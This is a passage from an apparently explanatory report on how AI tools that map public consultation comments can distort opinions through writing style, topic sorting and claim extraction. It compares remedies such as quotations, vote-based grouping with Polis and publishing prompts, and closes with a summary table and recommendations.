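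LEACE can also leave traces of language in the embeddings. After LEACE with true labels, a linear classifier scored only 0.58 at identifying the language of the Swiss summaries, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a small neural network still scored 0.92. It is unclear how much such traces would affect an opinion map.

A more ambitious method splits each embedding into a content part and a style part, so that a tool can group texts by content alone. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) tested style embeddings on simple reviews of food or drink. A classifier using either of two existing kinds of style embedding identified the topic 96 to 97% of the time, so both kinds still contained a lot of content. With their own method, accuracy fell to 52%, close to guessing.

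The method did much worse on 20,000 news headlines. A language model had written the training examples, including headlines that changed the original's topic but kept its grammatical structure, and the learned "style" mostly captured that structure. When the researchers combined the content of a headline about West Australians boasting of their lettuce with the style of one about flights to Vietnam, they got "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians."

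A consultation tool with this fault would remove sentence structure but could leave formality and vocabulary unchanged. It might also damage comments like "The 14 be late", where the grammar carries meaning. Wibisono and Wang add that research on style embeddings usually treats sentiment as style. Under that definition, removing style from comments on bus fares could remove the difference between welcoming a rise and condemning it.

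### Sorting by topic without embeddings

When a language model sorts the claims into topics, as in Talk to the City Turbo, any writing style left in them can't distort an embedding, but it may still affect which topic the model chooses.

Sorting can also introduce new errors. Talk to the City analysed discussions from Taiwan's AI Assembly, a series of workshops in 2023 with more than 400 participants. One person had asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce patients' trips to hospital, and another whether technology would reduce the number of people accompanying them. One version of the report merged these into a claim that caregivers might visit less often, which lost the point about patients. Turan and McKenzie write that fewer topics are easier to skim but mix more ideas together. They kept the long list, in which the model had created the maximum of ten subtopics per topic.

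Some tools sort comments without extracting claims. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, its Sensemaker toolkit has a language model sort statements into topics, and a statement can belong to several. A comment about fares and park lights could therefore count under both topics without being rewritten. Skipping extraction keeps the model from adding content at that step, though it can still overlook a subject.

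A comment's topic doesn't determine its opinion, since supporters and opponents of a fare rise both belong under "fares". Hobbs and Green, in *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes*, argue that people often answer open questions with narrow statements that stand in for broader attitudes. One resident might complain about a cancelled bus and another about the price of petrol, though both want more spending on public transport. A topic list would separate their comments even if the model made no mistakes.

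### Grouping people by their votes

Polis groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements, not by how they write. *Public Opinion Map Study Group* describes the steps. Each person's votes form a list of numbers, which principal component analysis reduces to two while keeping as much of the variation as possible. K-means then groups the participants, and the silhouette score determines the number of groups. Finally, a statistical test finds the statements on which a group's votes stand out.

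Suppose the map places residents by their votes, counting agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Residents vote on "The council should raise bus fares" and "The council should repair the park lights". Two residents who disagree with the first and agree with the second are both placed at (−1, 1), however differently they write. Someone who writes nothing can still affect the map by voting.

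Style can still matter before the vote, because people may pass on a statement they find hard to read. Nobody can vote for an opinion that isn't on the list, and the votes don't show why people agree.

The main drawback is that this method needs many people to vote. Tech Brew's *How a small Kentucky city used AI to help chart a course* (2025) reports that residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted nearly 4,000 responses and cast more than 1 million votes in a month, or about 250 votes per response. It would take 4 million votes for 1,000 people to vote on all of 4,000 statements, so in practice most people see only some of them. An organiser who already has comments can't use this method without asking the public to vote on them.

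Organisers can combine extraction with voting. In Jigsaw's conversations, participants voted on propositions that AI had generated from what they said. The model could still omit or distort opinions, but votes can help to find a style confound. If a map shows formal and informal objections to the fare rise as separate themes, an organiser can put a claim from each to a vote. If nearly the same people agree with both claims, the themes probably express the same opinion.

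### Publishing the prompt and the model

Publishing the prompt and the model's name, as the Hiroshima AI Lab advises, lets outsiders look for errors but doesn't fix them. Talk to the City partly does this already, since its code is open and, according to the AI Objectives Institute, anyone can export the data used in a report. But a particular report may not have used the default prompt in the code. An organiser should publish the exact prompt, including its examples, along with the model version, the cluster settings and the number of comments that yielded no claims.

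Outsiders also need to be able to run the model. Lequeu and colleagues favour small open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, over commercial models that leave public bodies dependent on private companies. If a company withdraws its model, nobody can repeat the analysis. Publishing the prompt before a consultation closes could let campaigners write comments designed to yield as many claims as possible. Publishing it afterwards avoids this, at least the first time the prompt is used.

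### Comparing the options

| Option | Dropped opinions | Added or changed content | Leftover style | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embed spans | No help | Prevents rewriting errors | Makes it worse | Grand Débat clusters, which favoured claims | Missing context |
| Attach quotations | No help | Makes errors visible | No help | Viewers' reactions in Michigan | Privacy and checking time |
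| Compare two maps | Finds comments with no claims | Finds some errors | Little help | None | Staff time |
| Ask participants | Helps if they can add claims | Corrects errors they notice | Little help | 12 people in Michigan | Follow-up contact |
| Remove style from embeddings | No help | No help | Might help | Tests on language and source | Lost opinions |
| Sort by topic | No help | Can add errors by merging | Avoids its effect on embeddings | Talk to the City reports | Mixed or overlong topics |
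| Group by votes | Lets people back others' statements | Avoids it if participants write the statements | Doesn't directly affect groups | Use of Polis | Many votes |
| Publish prompt and model | Lets outsiders check | Lets outsiders check | Lets outsiders check | None on style | Possible gaming |

For comments already collected, the best first steps are probably to attach quotations to the claims and to read every comment from which the model extracted no claims. Both can use the tool's existing output, and together they cover the two failures that are hardest to see on a map. For a new consultation, showing people their claims before they leave the page would catch many of the same errors earlier, when the only person who knows what the comment meant can still correct them. Erasing style from embeddings should wait until someone has tested it on matched pairs, because a mistake could merge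 or separate opinions without changing any text that readers can check.
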